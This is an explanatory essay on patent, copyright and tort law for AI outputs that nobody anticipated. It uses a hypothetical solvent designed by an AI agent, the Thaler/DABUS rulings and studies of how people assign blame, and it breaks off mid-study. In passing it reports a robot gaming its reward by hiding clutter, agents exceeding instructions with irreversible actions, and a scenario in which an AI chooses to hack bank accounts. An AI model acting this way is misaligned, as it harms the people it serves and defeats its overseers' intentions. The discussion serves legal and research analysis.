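# Who is responsible for AI outputs that no developer anticipated

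## The problem and the legal terms it uses

AI systems now write texts, design products and take actions that nobody at the companies behind them intended or specifically expected. Any such result is an *unanticipated output*, and it can cause legal trouble in two quite different places. If it is valuable, someone will want to own it, and that is a matter for patent and copyright law. If it hurts someone, the injured person will want compensation, and that falls under tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongful harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the two as a single failure: neither the harm nor the value that AI agents produce reliably reaches an identifiable legal person. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.)

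A hypothetical example raises both problems. A firm that sells industrial cleaning fluids asks its AI agent for a cheaper solvent. The agent searches the chemical literature, runs simulations and designs a compound that nobody at the firm or at the company that trained the underlying model had in mind. The compound works, and the firm sells it for eight months before a worker in a customer's machine shop loses the feeling in both hands. Nobody had considered that the compound might react with protective gloves. It reacts slowly with the lining of one brand, and the product of that reaction passes through skin and damages nerves. The firm is drafting a patent application and asks who invented the solvent, while the worker asks who must pay for the injury.

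People may be tempted to answer "nobody" to both questions, seemingly for the same reason, because no human had the output in mind beforehand. The main issue is whether the reason really is the same.

### Why trained models do things nobody programmed

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down the steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains how developers instead build today's general-purpose models through deep learning. They choose the data, the network's structure and a measure of success. The network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. When its output misses the target, an algorithm shifts the weights a little so that the next attempt comes closer, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they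 want and penalise the ones they don't. No one writes out how the model should do the task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the resulting behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

Developers may not know how their own model does even simple tasks. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how researchers looked inside a Claude model while it added 36 and 59. Nobody had built in a method for arithmetic. They found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining the last digit exactly. The same researchers, who worked at the company that made the model and had full access to it, also set out to show that it writes rhyming verse without planning ahead. They found instead that it chooses a rhyme word before starting the line.

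Rewards add a further difficulty, because a developer can only reward what it manages to specify. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which can earn the reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. Their paper collects 26 accounts of trained systems surprising the researchers who worked with them, and many of the surprises were welcome. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board, where players learn to use only the third or fourth. Onlookers suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped to win the game. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both the discoveries and the misbehaviour. This fits the solvent case fairly well, since the agent searched for exactly what the firm requested, something cheap that dissolves grease,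 and gloves were not among the criteria.

Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that developers cause nearly all of AI's unpredictability themselves. They could build on simpler and more transparent methods such as decision trees, but decline to because the results would be less accurate. He considers the objection that unpredictability comes from the technology itself and from the limits of what any designer can know, and finds it persuasive but incomplete. The objection is probably stronger than he allows, since a decision tree could not do most of what people buy AI agents for, and the real alternative is often no agent at all. But his point partly holds, because a developer that chooses a less transparent method knows it will get some behaviour it did not specify, even though it does not know which.

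### What "unanticipated" can mean

People who call an AI output unanticipated may mean any of three things, and they seldom say which.

They may mean that nobody predicted the *exact output*. This is the weakest claim and is nearly always true. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of an image generator, which everyone knows will produce a picture, though no one can tell which one. An agent is less predictable because its course of action varies as well as its end product. In the paper's example, an agent told to report on the cost of cutting emissions might instead report on the ethics of adapting to climate change.

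Or they may mean that nobody predicted the *ability*. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can forecast fairly well how a model's general performance will improve with size and data, but not which specific things it will be able to do. An ability may stay unknown until a user happens to enter an input that triggers it. One company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) describes the change in engineering practice behind this. Engineers who wanted a model to copy phrases from its input used to add a mechanism for copying. Now they train a general model and test whether it copies. An ability that appears although nobody set out to build it is called an *emergent capability*.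 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists such abilities among the obstacles to managing risk, though how far developers can predict them has to be determined by experiment.

The remaining possibility is that nobody predicted the *type of harm*. This is much rarer than it sounds. No one can predict which false citation a chatbot will make up, but by now every lawyer has reason to know that chatbots make up citations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) therefore argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, and that lawyers who file invented cases cannot claim that the error was unimaginable. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) takes seriously the same idea about agents in general, that failures can be foreseeable as a class when no single failure is. He cautions that foreseeing the class may establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but does not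 settle how a court should divide the fault between a user and a developer.

Harms that no one predicted also become predictable as news of them spreads. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, after published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, a deployer knows or ought to know that further harm of that kind could occur.

In the solvent case, no one expected the exact output. The ability did not surprise the firm, which was using the agent to design chemicals, but it may have surprised the developer if the developer had never tested for chemistry. Whether the type of harm was surprising depends on how it is described. No one expected a reaction with a glove lining, but an injury from a new industrial chemical would surprise no one. Much of the dispute about responsibility for AI depends on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. A patent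 examiner asks whether a person had the compound itself in mind, while a judge in an injury case asks about the harm. The claim that no one could have anticipated an output may therefore be true for the purposes of a patent but irrelevant to an injury case.

### The firm's question: conception and authorship

In US patent law, the inventor is the person who *conceived* the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) repeats the courts' long-standing definition of conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A "general goal or research plan", such as a request for a cheaper solvent, is not enough.

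The USPTO treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. They may generate ideas, but under the court rulings only a human being can be an inventor. If no person conceived the solvent, it has no inventor for the firm to name. The firm's best argument would be that one of its chemists did more than ask, perhaps by working the agent's suggestions into a structure that she could describe in every detail. In practice an examiner may never raise the matter. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and most countries do not make applicants explain how they arrived at an invention, according to *Creating and inventing with AI*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization. To decide who the inventor is, a British court first identifies the core idea of the invention and then looks for its "actual deviser", according to the same guide.

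The matching rule in US copyright law is *human authorship*, which requires that a human being create the work in the first instance. If the agent also wrote the handling manual for the solvent, the firm may have no copyright in the text, except in the parts its staff wrote or reshaped. WIPO notes that the main international treaty on copyright does not define an author, but that much of copyright law assumes a human one. The usual justifications for copyright explain this assumption. One is that people deserve rights in what their labour or personality has produced, and another is that the rights encourage people to create. Neither applies to a language model, because it has no labour to reward and needs no encouragement.

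### The worker's question: negligence, products and strict liability

The worker first has to decide whom to sue. The *developer* trained and released the model. The *deployer*, which in the example is the firm, put it to use in a product or an organisation. Contracts between the two often settle questions of ownership and liability. WIPO cites a 2024 study of 13 AI companies' terms of service, which found that they tend to assign ownership of outputs to the user. The terms typically also leave the user liable if an output infringes someone's copyright. Such a contract cannot create a patent that the law refuses, and it does not bind the worker, who never signed it.

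Her most likely claim is *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends it as the best main basis for governing injuries from the most advanced models, because it is general and flexible, although earlier scholars mostly preferred other forms of liability. US state courts look for five elements, which Abungu sets out. Applied to the firm, they come to this:

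- *Duty*: the firm owed the worker an obligation of care.
- *Breach*: it failed to meet that obligation, for instance by skipping tests that a careful maker would have run.
- *Factual causation*: without the failure, her hands would be unharmed.
- *Proximate cause*: the link between the failure and the harm is close enough for liability to be fair.
- *Injury*: she suffered actual damage.

British lawyers cover much the same ground with four elements, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives as duty, breach, causation and loss.

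*Foreseeability* matters at three of these points in US cases: duty, which the judge decides, and breach and proximate cause, which usually go to the jury. The test is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of the relevant kind, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. A solvent maker that never thought about gloves can therefore still lose if a reasonable solvent maker would have thought about them. The test is harder to apply to AI agents because one instruction may lead to hundreds of decisions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concludes that users cannot always foresee these decisions, though they can often foresee the steps that a task plainly requires.

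The *level of generality* is how broadly one describes the harm before asking whether anyone could have foreseen it. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasize the particular chain of events. The worker's lawyer will say that an untested chemical hurt someone who handled it, while the firm's lawyer will say that a novel compound reacted with one manufacturer's glove lining to form a substance unknown to toxicology. Both descriptions are accurate, and the case may well depend on which one the court adopts, but the meaning of "foreseeable" doesn't settle that choice.

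She could also bring a claim under *product liability*, which makes the makers and sellers of defective products liable for the harm those products cause. Her argument would then be about what was wrong with the solvent rather than how the firm behaved. She could try the same claim against the developer by arguing that the agent itself is a product with a defective design. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that legal scholars have proposed this, but that no established doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

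*Strict liability* means liability without proof of carelessness. Product liability is often strict, but not always, and strict liability also exists outside product law. Under one American rule that Mukherjee and Chang cite, the keeper of an abnormally dangerous domestic animal is liable however careful he was, but only if he knew or had reason to know of the danger.

A California statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence in itself. As Yao observes, the statute leaves open how a court should divide responsibility among the parties who may still be liable.

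### Liability, responsibility and accountability

*Legal liability* means a court can order someone to pay. *Moral responsibility* means someone deserves blame. *Accountability* means having to explain a result and answer for it. People often use these three terms as if they meant the same thing.

A person or firm can be liable for a harm, to blame for it, or required to answer for it without being all three. Under a strict liability rule, a firm might have to pay even if everyone there behaved well. A manager who dismissed a chemist's doubts deserves blame even if a worker's claim later fails for lack of proof. A lawyer who signs a court filing has to answer for its contents no matter which tool drafted it, as *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* points out. AI developers may find it harder to explain a harmful output than to pay for the harm, since Anthropic admits it does not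 understand how its models do most of what they do.

The model itself is a poor candidate for blame. According to Mukherjee and Chang, Western law and philosophy require a moral agent to be a conscious self with intentions and rational judgement, and present systems lack the consciousness and culpability on which human accountability rests. If the model can't be blamed, there may be some acts of learning machines for which no human can fairly be held responsible either, a problem the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the *responsibility gap* in 2004. Even if he is right and the worker has nobody to blame, she might still be able to sue a company, because a legislature can make companies pay for harm without a finding that anyone there did wrong.

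## Court rulings that only a human can invent or author

Most of the leading rulings on machine invention come from test cases brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist. He applied for patents in several countries on a food and drink container and an emergency light beacon, naming DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the sole inventor of both. He also tried to register a copyright in a picture, with a system called the Creativity Machine as its sole author. In these applications he disclaimed any creative part, and the courts accepted this. The USPTO did not dispute his account, and nobody in the British proceedings investigated whether DABUS had done the work. The judges therefore ruled on outputs presented as having no human contributor. They left open how much a human must contribute, which matters more to a firm like the solvent maker.

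### Inventors under the US and British patent statutes

The main US patent ruling is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. The judges set aside the nature of invention and any rights an AI system might have, which they called "metaphysical matters", and turned to the Patent Act, which since 2011 has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the thing. The Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a different statute, that Congress uses "individual" to mean a human being unless it gives some sign otherwise. The judges found no such sign in the Patent Act. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never as "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Thaler had supplied that statement on DABUS's behalf. The judges did not decide whether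 an AI system can form beliefs, but said that nothing before them showed that one can.

Thaler noted that other parts of the Act use "whoever", which includes companies. The court replied that a non-human's ability to infringe a patent has no bearing on whether it can be an inventor. Patent law can therefore hold a company liable for infringement even though a company cannot be an inventor. Thaler also relied on a provision that patentability must not depend on how someone made the invention. The court answered that this provision concerns whether an invention is obvious, not who may be its inventor. He also argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation, which the court called speculative. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

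British judges reached the same result under a differently worded statute. The Patents Act 1977 allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone who was already entitled to the invention when the inventor made it (usually an employer), or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Every claim must trace back to the inventor, whom the Act defines as the "actual deviser". In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), Lord Kitchin held for a unanimous court that the deviser must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. DABUS was not a person of any kind, so Thaler could not claim a patent through it.

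Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf under a rule called accession. He added that he had designed DABUS to make inventions, so they were "by no means unexpected". Lord Kitchin replied that accession applies to physical property that comes from other physical property, and that there was no principled basis for extending it to ideas. Thaler was in effect claiming to have anticipated the kind of output, though by his own account not the container or the beacon, and the claim did not help his case.

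Lord Kitchin also said that the result "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. An applicant who was less scrupulous, or who had no interest in a test case, would have made that claim.

Jowitt (2024), in *Tomorrow You Shall Cease to Be a Marionette*, objects that the British statute didn't require this reading. Its definition of an inventor doesn't contain the word "person", and the precedent Lord Kitchin cited for "natural person" rests on an earlier judgment that, according to Jowitt, doesn't contain that requirement. Jowitt contrasts this with the reasoning of an Australian judge who ruled for DABUS in 2021 because words ending in "-or" or "-er" name whatever performs an action, so an inventor can be a thing, as a dishwasher can. An appeal court reversed him in 2022, but it openly based its decision on the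 purpose of patents, which it said was to reward people for their ingenuity. Jowitt wishes the British court had argued the same way. He is probably right that the word "deviser" in the British definition doesn't settle the matter alone. But another section requires applicants to identify the "person or persons" they believe to be the inventor, and Jowitt accepts that this implies some kind of person. DABUS was neither a natural person nor a legal one, so Thaler would have lost on that reading too.

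South Africa has granted patents that name DABUS as the inventor. The Federal Circuit gave this no weight because the South African office was not interpreting the US statute. The European Patent Office refused Thaler's application. Singh, Sareen and Joshi report in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that US, EU and Indian law all still require the inventor to be a natural person.

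### Authors under the US Copyright Act

Copyright required more interpretation because the Copyright Act doesn't define "author". In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, inferred that an author must be human from the Act's other provisions. Authors own property from the moment they create a work. Their rights last for their lifetime plus 70 years, and some pass to a widow, widower or children. Authors sign documents to transfer copyright, and they have a nationality and a domicile. Joint authors intend to merge their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools with owners who repair them.

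The court said that none of these features is a necessary condition for authorship. Authors can be childless, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when the law did not let them own property. It reasoned that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

The judges also found support in history. The Copyright Office formally adopted its human authorship rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act. In 1978, a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copyright reported that a computer is an "inert instrument" that can do only what someone directs it to do. This is plainly wrong about present-day models, for the reasons the previous section gave. But the court used the report as evidence of what Congress understood by "author" in 1976, and for that purpose the commission's view only needs to have been widespread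 at the time.

Thaler also argued that the machine was in effect his employee, since the Act treats an employer as the author of what its employees produce. The court answered that the employer is only "considered" the author, and that a human must still have created the work.

Finally, Thaler argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The appeals court did not consider this. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, and the lower court held that he had waived any other account by failing to raise it there. On appeal he gave the point a single sentence. So although people cite the case to show that nobody owns AI art, it did not decide whether the user of an AI system can be the author of what the system produces. The judges said that the rule permits copyright in work made with AI, provided that the author is the person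 who "created, operated, or used" the AI.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that Thaler told the firm's writers he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. Another case then pending, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is closer to how people ordinarily use AI. The claimant used more than 600 prompts to refine an image, but the Copyright Office refused to register it.

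### How far the courts relied on the absence of a mind

When the courts denied rights to AI systems in these cases, they said very little about whether machines can think. The D.C. Circuit did write that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything", but this was one of seven textual clues it listed, and it added that Congress could deal with more capable machines when they arrive. The British judges said they were not deciding whether machine-made advances should be patentable. A legislature could change the result in any of these cases by amending a definition, even if nobody had learned anything new about machine minds.

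The word "individual" determines who is eligible to be an inventor, but an eligible person must also have *conceived* the invention, and US courts describe conception as a mental act. In a 2013 case, the Federal Circuit gave this as the reason companies and governments cannot be inventors. An eligible human can therefore still not be the inventor of something that an AI system produced.

### The conception test and the Patent Office's two attempts to apply it

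Conception is the first of two steps in inventing, as Seymore (2025) describes the process. In the second, the inventor *reduces the invention to practice*, either by making it or by describing it well enough for a skilled person to make it. Someone who only carries out the second step is not an inventor, however laborious the work. To prove conception, a person must be able to describe the invention in detail, including every feature that the patent claims. (A patent's *claims* are the numbered statements that define what the owner can stop others from doing.)

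The USPTO first explained how this applies to AI in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). The guidance borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor with other people. To qualify as an inventor, a person who worked alone with an AI system had to have contributed significantly to the conception, and the contribution could not be trivial compared with the whole invention. Owning or overseeing the system was not enough, nor was presenting it with a problem, although a carefully built prompt might be. A developer who designed or trained a system to solve a specific problem could sometimes qualify.

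In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of this guidance, reasoning that the test for joint inventors compares people with one another and an AI system is not a person. If one person used AI, examiners should now ask only whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. If several people did, examiners should apply the joint inventor test to them and treat the AI as equipment.

It is hard to say whether this makes things easier for applicants. Under the old guidance, a person working alone with an AI could qualify as an inventor by contributing one significant part of the idea. Now she must have had the whole idea in mind. But the USPTO no longer weighs her contribution against the machine's, and it accepts that inventors may take ideas from their tools. Much depends on what counts as having the idea in mind, which the USPTO leaves unclear. In one sentence it asks whether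 the person "possessed knowledge" of every feature of the claimed invention, and a chemist who has read an AI agent's report does possess that knowledge. But conception is defined as the *formation* of the idea in the inventor's mind, and the agent had produced the whole design before she read the report.

The 2024 guidance instructed examiners to reject any claim to an output that no human conceived, and the applicant could not fix the claim by naming somebody else. The new guidance instructs examiners to reject applications that name an AI system as inventor, but it doesn't cover applications that name a human who conceived nothing. *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, an article from the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, fairly criticizes the USPTO for merging the question of who conceived an invention with the question of whom the law allows an applicant to name. The gap in the new guidance can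 hardly make these outputs patentable, since the ordinary test requires somebody to have conceived the invention, but examiners now have less reason to check whether anyone did.

The US patent office's guidance does not bind the courts, and as of November 2026 judges had not ruled on its approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The lawyers expect accused infringers to argue often that a patent is invalid because no human conceived the invention. They also warn, citing the ruling in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, that one claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people did conceive.

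### Accidents, and the person who notices them

People made inventions by accident long before AI, and the courts developed rules for them. The 2024 guidance collects several of the cases. In *Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005), the Federal Circuit said that an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not a conception. The person must recognise and appreciate what they have created. In *Heard v. Burton* (1964), the court found that Dr Heard had not done so before his rivals filed their application. By implication, a chemist who finds something unexpected in a flask and recognises what it is can be its inventor, even though she never had it in mind beforehand.

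A related doctrine covers fields such as chemistry and biology, in which researchers often can't predict what an experiment will yield. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), an inventor hoped that a genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size. The court held that this hope did not amount to conception, because he had no definite idea whether or how the yeast would do it. In such cases, conception and reduction to practice can happen together when the experiment succeeds. A surprising result therefore doesn't generally rule out a patent, as long as a person comes to understand the result.

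There is an argument that a person can become the inventor of an AI system's unexpected output by recognising its value. It starts from the USPTO's comparison of AI systems to laboratory equipment. If the comparison holds, the output is a laboratory result, and the first person to understand an unexpected laboratory result may be an inventor. The Patent Act also refers to someone who "invented or discovered" the subject matter. The Federal Circuit noted in Thaler's case that an invention can be patentable without a "flash of creative genius" and can come out of routine testing.

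The 2024 guidance, by contrast, said that someone who merely recognises an AI output as an invention is not necessarily its inventor, particularly if any skilled person could see the output's use. It cited *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), in which the court refused to treat a party as having conceived an invention that it had taken from someone else and appreciated. That precedent now fits AI outputs awkwardly, because it depends on there being another inventor and the USPTO's present position is that an AI system cannot be one.

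A better argument against recognition is that an AI system may leave a person very little to recognise. In the accident cases, nobody had identified the useful thing until the chemist saw it, so her insight supplied the missing mental act. An AI agent can deliver a chemical structure together with its predicted properties and a list of uses. Thaler said in his petition to the Supreme Court, quoted by Fed Circuit Blog, that DABUS had conceived its inventions and then recognised their utility, without specific human guidance. If a system does work that way, the person who reads its report has learned about an invention, much as she would by reading a journal.

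The USPTO's rule for new plants supports the same conclusion. To get a plant patent, a person must have contributed to creating the plant and recognized that it was unique. But that rule comes from a separate section of the statute, and applying it to solvents would be a stretch.

Recognizing an invention in an AI system's output will probably count as a contribution to it when the recognition takes real work. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO said that a successful experiment on an AI system's output might sometimes be a significant contribution. It cited *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which a scientist became a joint inventor after an automated search tool found 292 biological sequences. He had identified them in the database and then run experiments to find out which tumours expressed the protein in question. The USPTO has withdrawn that guidance, but the court decisions it relied on remain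 law.

Copyright offers the user less. The Copyright Office refuses to register works from a process that "operates randomly or automatically" if no human author has contributed creatively, so randomness alone is apparently not the obstacle. But in a January 2025 report, which Mayer Brown summarises, the Office concluded that prompts alone are not enough, because they convey only ideas and present systems don't give users sufficient control over the result. A user's claim to authorship is therefore weaker the more the output surprises them. *Allen v. Perlmutter* may show whether hundreds of rounds of correction can make up for this lack of control.

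### Proposals to change the rule

In *AI inventions*, Villasenor (2023) proposes broadening the legal concept of conception so that people who use AI tools as extensions of their minds count as inventors of what results, even if the idea first appeared in the tool's output. He worries that if companies can't patent what AI systems find, they may invest less in finding it, and the public would lose the benefit. His proposal would also avoid the oddity of granting property rights to software.

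Villasenor's change would leave little of the original test. On a generous reading, a person who types a one-line request would have conceived whatever comes back, although the courts have said for decades that a general goal is not a conception. In *End of the line*, the patent firm EIP asks whether anyone wants a system that rewards companies for amassing processing power. The 2024 guidance raised a similar worry about "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". Neither objection defeats the argument from incentives, which depends on how much companies would cut back without patents, but both show that the change would be large.

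Sterne Kessler proposes letting the owners of inventions file patent applications without naming an inventor. This would be more honest, because nobody would have to pretend that a chemist conceived what an AI agent designed. Congress would presumably have to amend the law, because the current Patent Act requires an application to name the inventor.

Burk (2021), however, argues that existing patent doctrine can accommodate AI and that talk of "emergent" discovery is overblown. His claim about doctrine may hold up better than his claim about the technology. Professional bodies were already divided when the USPTO consulted them in 2023. The American Intellectual Property Law Association said that humans still made the core inventive decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, said that AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a human had only directed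 it towards a problem. FICPI's description fits the solvent firm's agent.

### Who could patent the solvent

The person who typed the firm's request set only a goal and did not conceive the compound. The firm cannot be an inventor because it is a company, and owning the agent does not change that. The developer of the underlying model has no better claim, since it trained a general system without any particular solvent in mind.

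That leaves the firm's chemists as possible inventors. Suppose one of them read the agent's report, recognised the compound as promising and passed it to the patent department. The firm would argue that her ability to describe the compound completely amounts to conception under the 2025 guidance. A rival would answer that she learned of it from the agent, and would probably have the stronger argument. Suppose instead that the agent proposed forty candidates with only rough predictions, and the chemist synthesised a dozen. If she found that one behaved in a way nobody had predicted, and altered its structure to make it stable, she would be much more like the scientists in the older cases.

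The wording of the request would matter too. 商傳媒 gives an example from cancer research. Someone who supplies particular patients' genetic data and tells the system to find genes that meet stated conditions has a fairly strong claim to inventorship. Someone who asks for every possible therapy in the data will need to show creative selection or testing afterwards. The lawyers therefore advise companies to keep their prompts. This is sensible, but a prompt as general as "find us a cheaper solvent" would mainly help the opposing party in a dispute.

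Who counts as the inventor can also differ from claim to claim. If a chemist worked out for herself how to dilute the solvent for use on aluminium, she conceived that method and the firm can claim it. That does not make her the inventor of the compound, and a claim to the compound might endanger the whole patent.

If no human qualifies, the right does not pass to anyone else. British law requires every applicant to claim through an inventor, so without an inventor nobody has a valid claim. The US trial court in Thaler's copyright case reasoned similarly that the machine had no copyright in the picture to transfer to him. The firm could still try to keep the formula secret, as the lawyers in 商傳媒 suggest for inventions with no clear human inventor, although they warn that using public AI tools can compromise secrecy. But a competitor could buy the solvent, work out the formula by analysis,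 and make and sell the same compound, because nobody would hold the patent.

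## Whether the human conception rule carries over to harm

If no chemist conceived the solvent, the firm cannot patent it. When the injured worker sues, the firm's lawyers may try to make use of that defeat. Nobody thought of this compound, they could say, so nobody can be at fault for what it did. In steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. People earn credit for an output only if they conceived it.
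2. Blame follows credit, so people who earn no credit for an output earn no blame for it either.
3. Nobody conceived the solvent.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for the worker's injury.

The conclusion does follow from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false one.

Step 1 is a fair description of US patent law, but lawmakers and judges elsewhere have assigned credit differently. Mukherjee and Chang point to a British copyright rule for computer-generated works, which treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. They also cite a 2023 ruling in which the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture because the user's detailed prompts and repeated adjustments amounted to an "intellectual investment". It would be odd if a worker's chance of compensation depended on these local decisions about who should own things.

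Step 3 is true if the chemist only forwarded the agent's report, but in other cases it may be impossible to prove. Mukherjee and Chang describe a scholar whose research agent notices that she often asks about comparative constitutional law and starts adding foreign cases to its reports without being told to. If one of those cases gives her an idea, she can say that the agent suggested it, or that the agent was only extending her own interests. They argue that even a complete log would not settle the question, because it records inputs and outputs but not where an idea came from. They probably overstate how common this is, since a one-line request for a cheaper solvent is easy to tell apart from the forty-page report that comes back. But where they are right, a defendant who relies on step 3 can't prove that step.

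Most of the weight falls on step 2.

### Inventing a product and being careless with it

Conception and fault can each occur without the other, so the lack of one isn't evidence about the other. Suppose a chemist designs the solvent entirely in her head, without knowing that it reacts with a glove lining. She is its inventor, but a negligence claim could fail if she and the firm ran every test that a careful maker would run. Now suppose the agent designs the compound, nobody at the firm understands it, and the firm ships it untested. The solvent has no inventor, but the worker has a strong claim.

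| | Patent and copyright | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To reward and encourage human invention and creative work | To compensate injured people and encourage care |
| Mental state required | For a patent, a person must form the idea; for copyright, a person must contribute creatively | None in particular; a defendant can be careless without noticing |
| How specific the human's idea must be | For a patent, a definite idea of the complete invention; for copyright, control over the expression and not only the general idea | A reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind |
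| Result if no human qualifies | Nobody owns the output, and the public may use it | Nobody pays, and the victim keeps the loss |

An inventor must have had the whole invention in mind, so no one can patent a compound merely because she ought to have thought of it. A defendant can be negligent without having thought about the danger, and that failure is often the basis of the complaint. Even if no one at the firm pictured the compound, the firm could still have had good reason to expect that an untested industrial chemical might hurt someone's hands.

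The last row of the table shows why judges can strictly require a human mind when deciding who invented something but not when deciding who is responsible for harm. If nobody qualifies as the inventor of the solvent, competitors may copy it and customers may get it more cheaply. Some investment may be lost, as Villasenor fears, but no identifiable person is worse off than before. In the injury case, by contrast, the worker pays for her own injury if nobody qualifies as a wrongdoer.

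The firm could argue that it is unfair to make it pay for its agent's harmful surprises when the law gives it no patent for the good ones. This has some force, but a patent is not the only benefit from an invention. The firm sold the solvent for eight months and kept the money. It only lacks the right to stop others from selling the same thing. Making it pay for injuries therefore puts the cost on a company that has already profited.

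### How people assign credit and blame

Step 2 is also a claim about ordinary moral judgement, and psychologists have tested a similar claim. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each person read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. In some versions, Robin had written the post without AI, using information from the internet. In others, Robin had used a standard chatbot or a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

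Robin received less credit for using the standard chatbot than for writing unaided, by about 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. Using the chatbot did not reduce blame in any of the three countries. British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using it, and the differences in the US and China were small enough to be chance. (A programming error spoiled the comparison group in Singapore.) One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." When Robin used the personalised model, credit returned to roughly the level for unaided work, and some participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own ideas. Participants seem to have given credit for what Robin contributed and blame for what Robin failed to check.

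This counts against step 2, but less than it may seem to. In every version, Robin only skims the post, so participants could always blame Robin's carelessness. A defender of the transfer argument would want to discuss a careful user whose AI system does harm that no check would have caught, and the experiment didn't test that case.

Some evidence on the other side suggests that people assign blame partly according to whose idea the harmful act was. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user an average of 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the user's average fell to 50 and the AI's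 rose to 74. Participants therefore still gave the user substantial blame in the second case, even though the user had asked for nothing illegal.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. When the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, participants judged it about as much a cause of the losses as the AI that did the hacking, and they now attributed less to the user. They judged the developer much the same way when it had run the tests and ignored the results. In that version, where the user ordered the hacking, they even thought the developer better able to foresee the outcome than the user. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have meant that the developer could foresee the system attacking banks in general, rather than this user making it attack these accounts. If so, participants thought of the harm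 in broad terms without being told to.

Juries have to divide fault among people and companies, since an AI system cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign the fault they would have given the AI system. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and asked each to judge two of four accidents, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system in at least one. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

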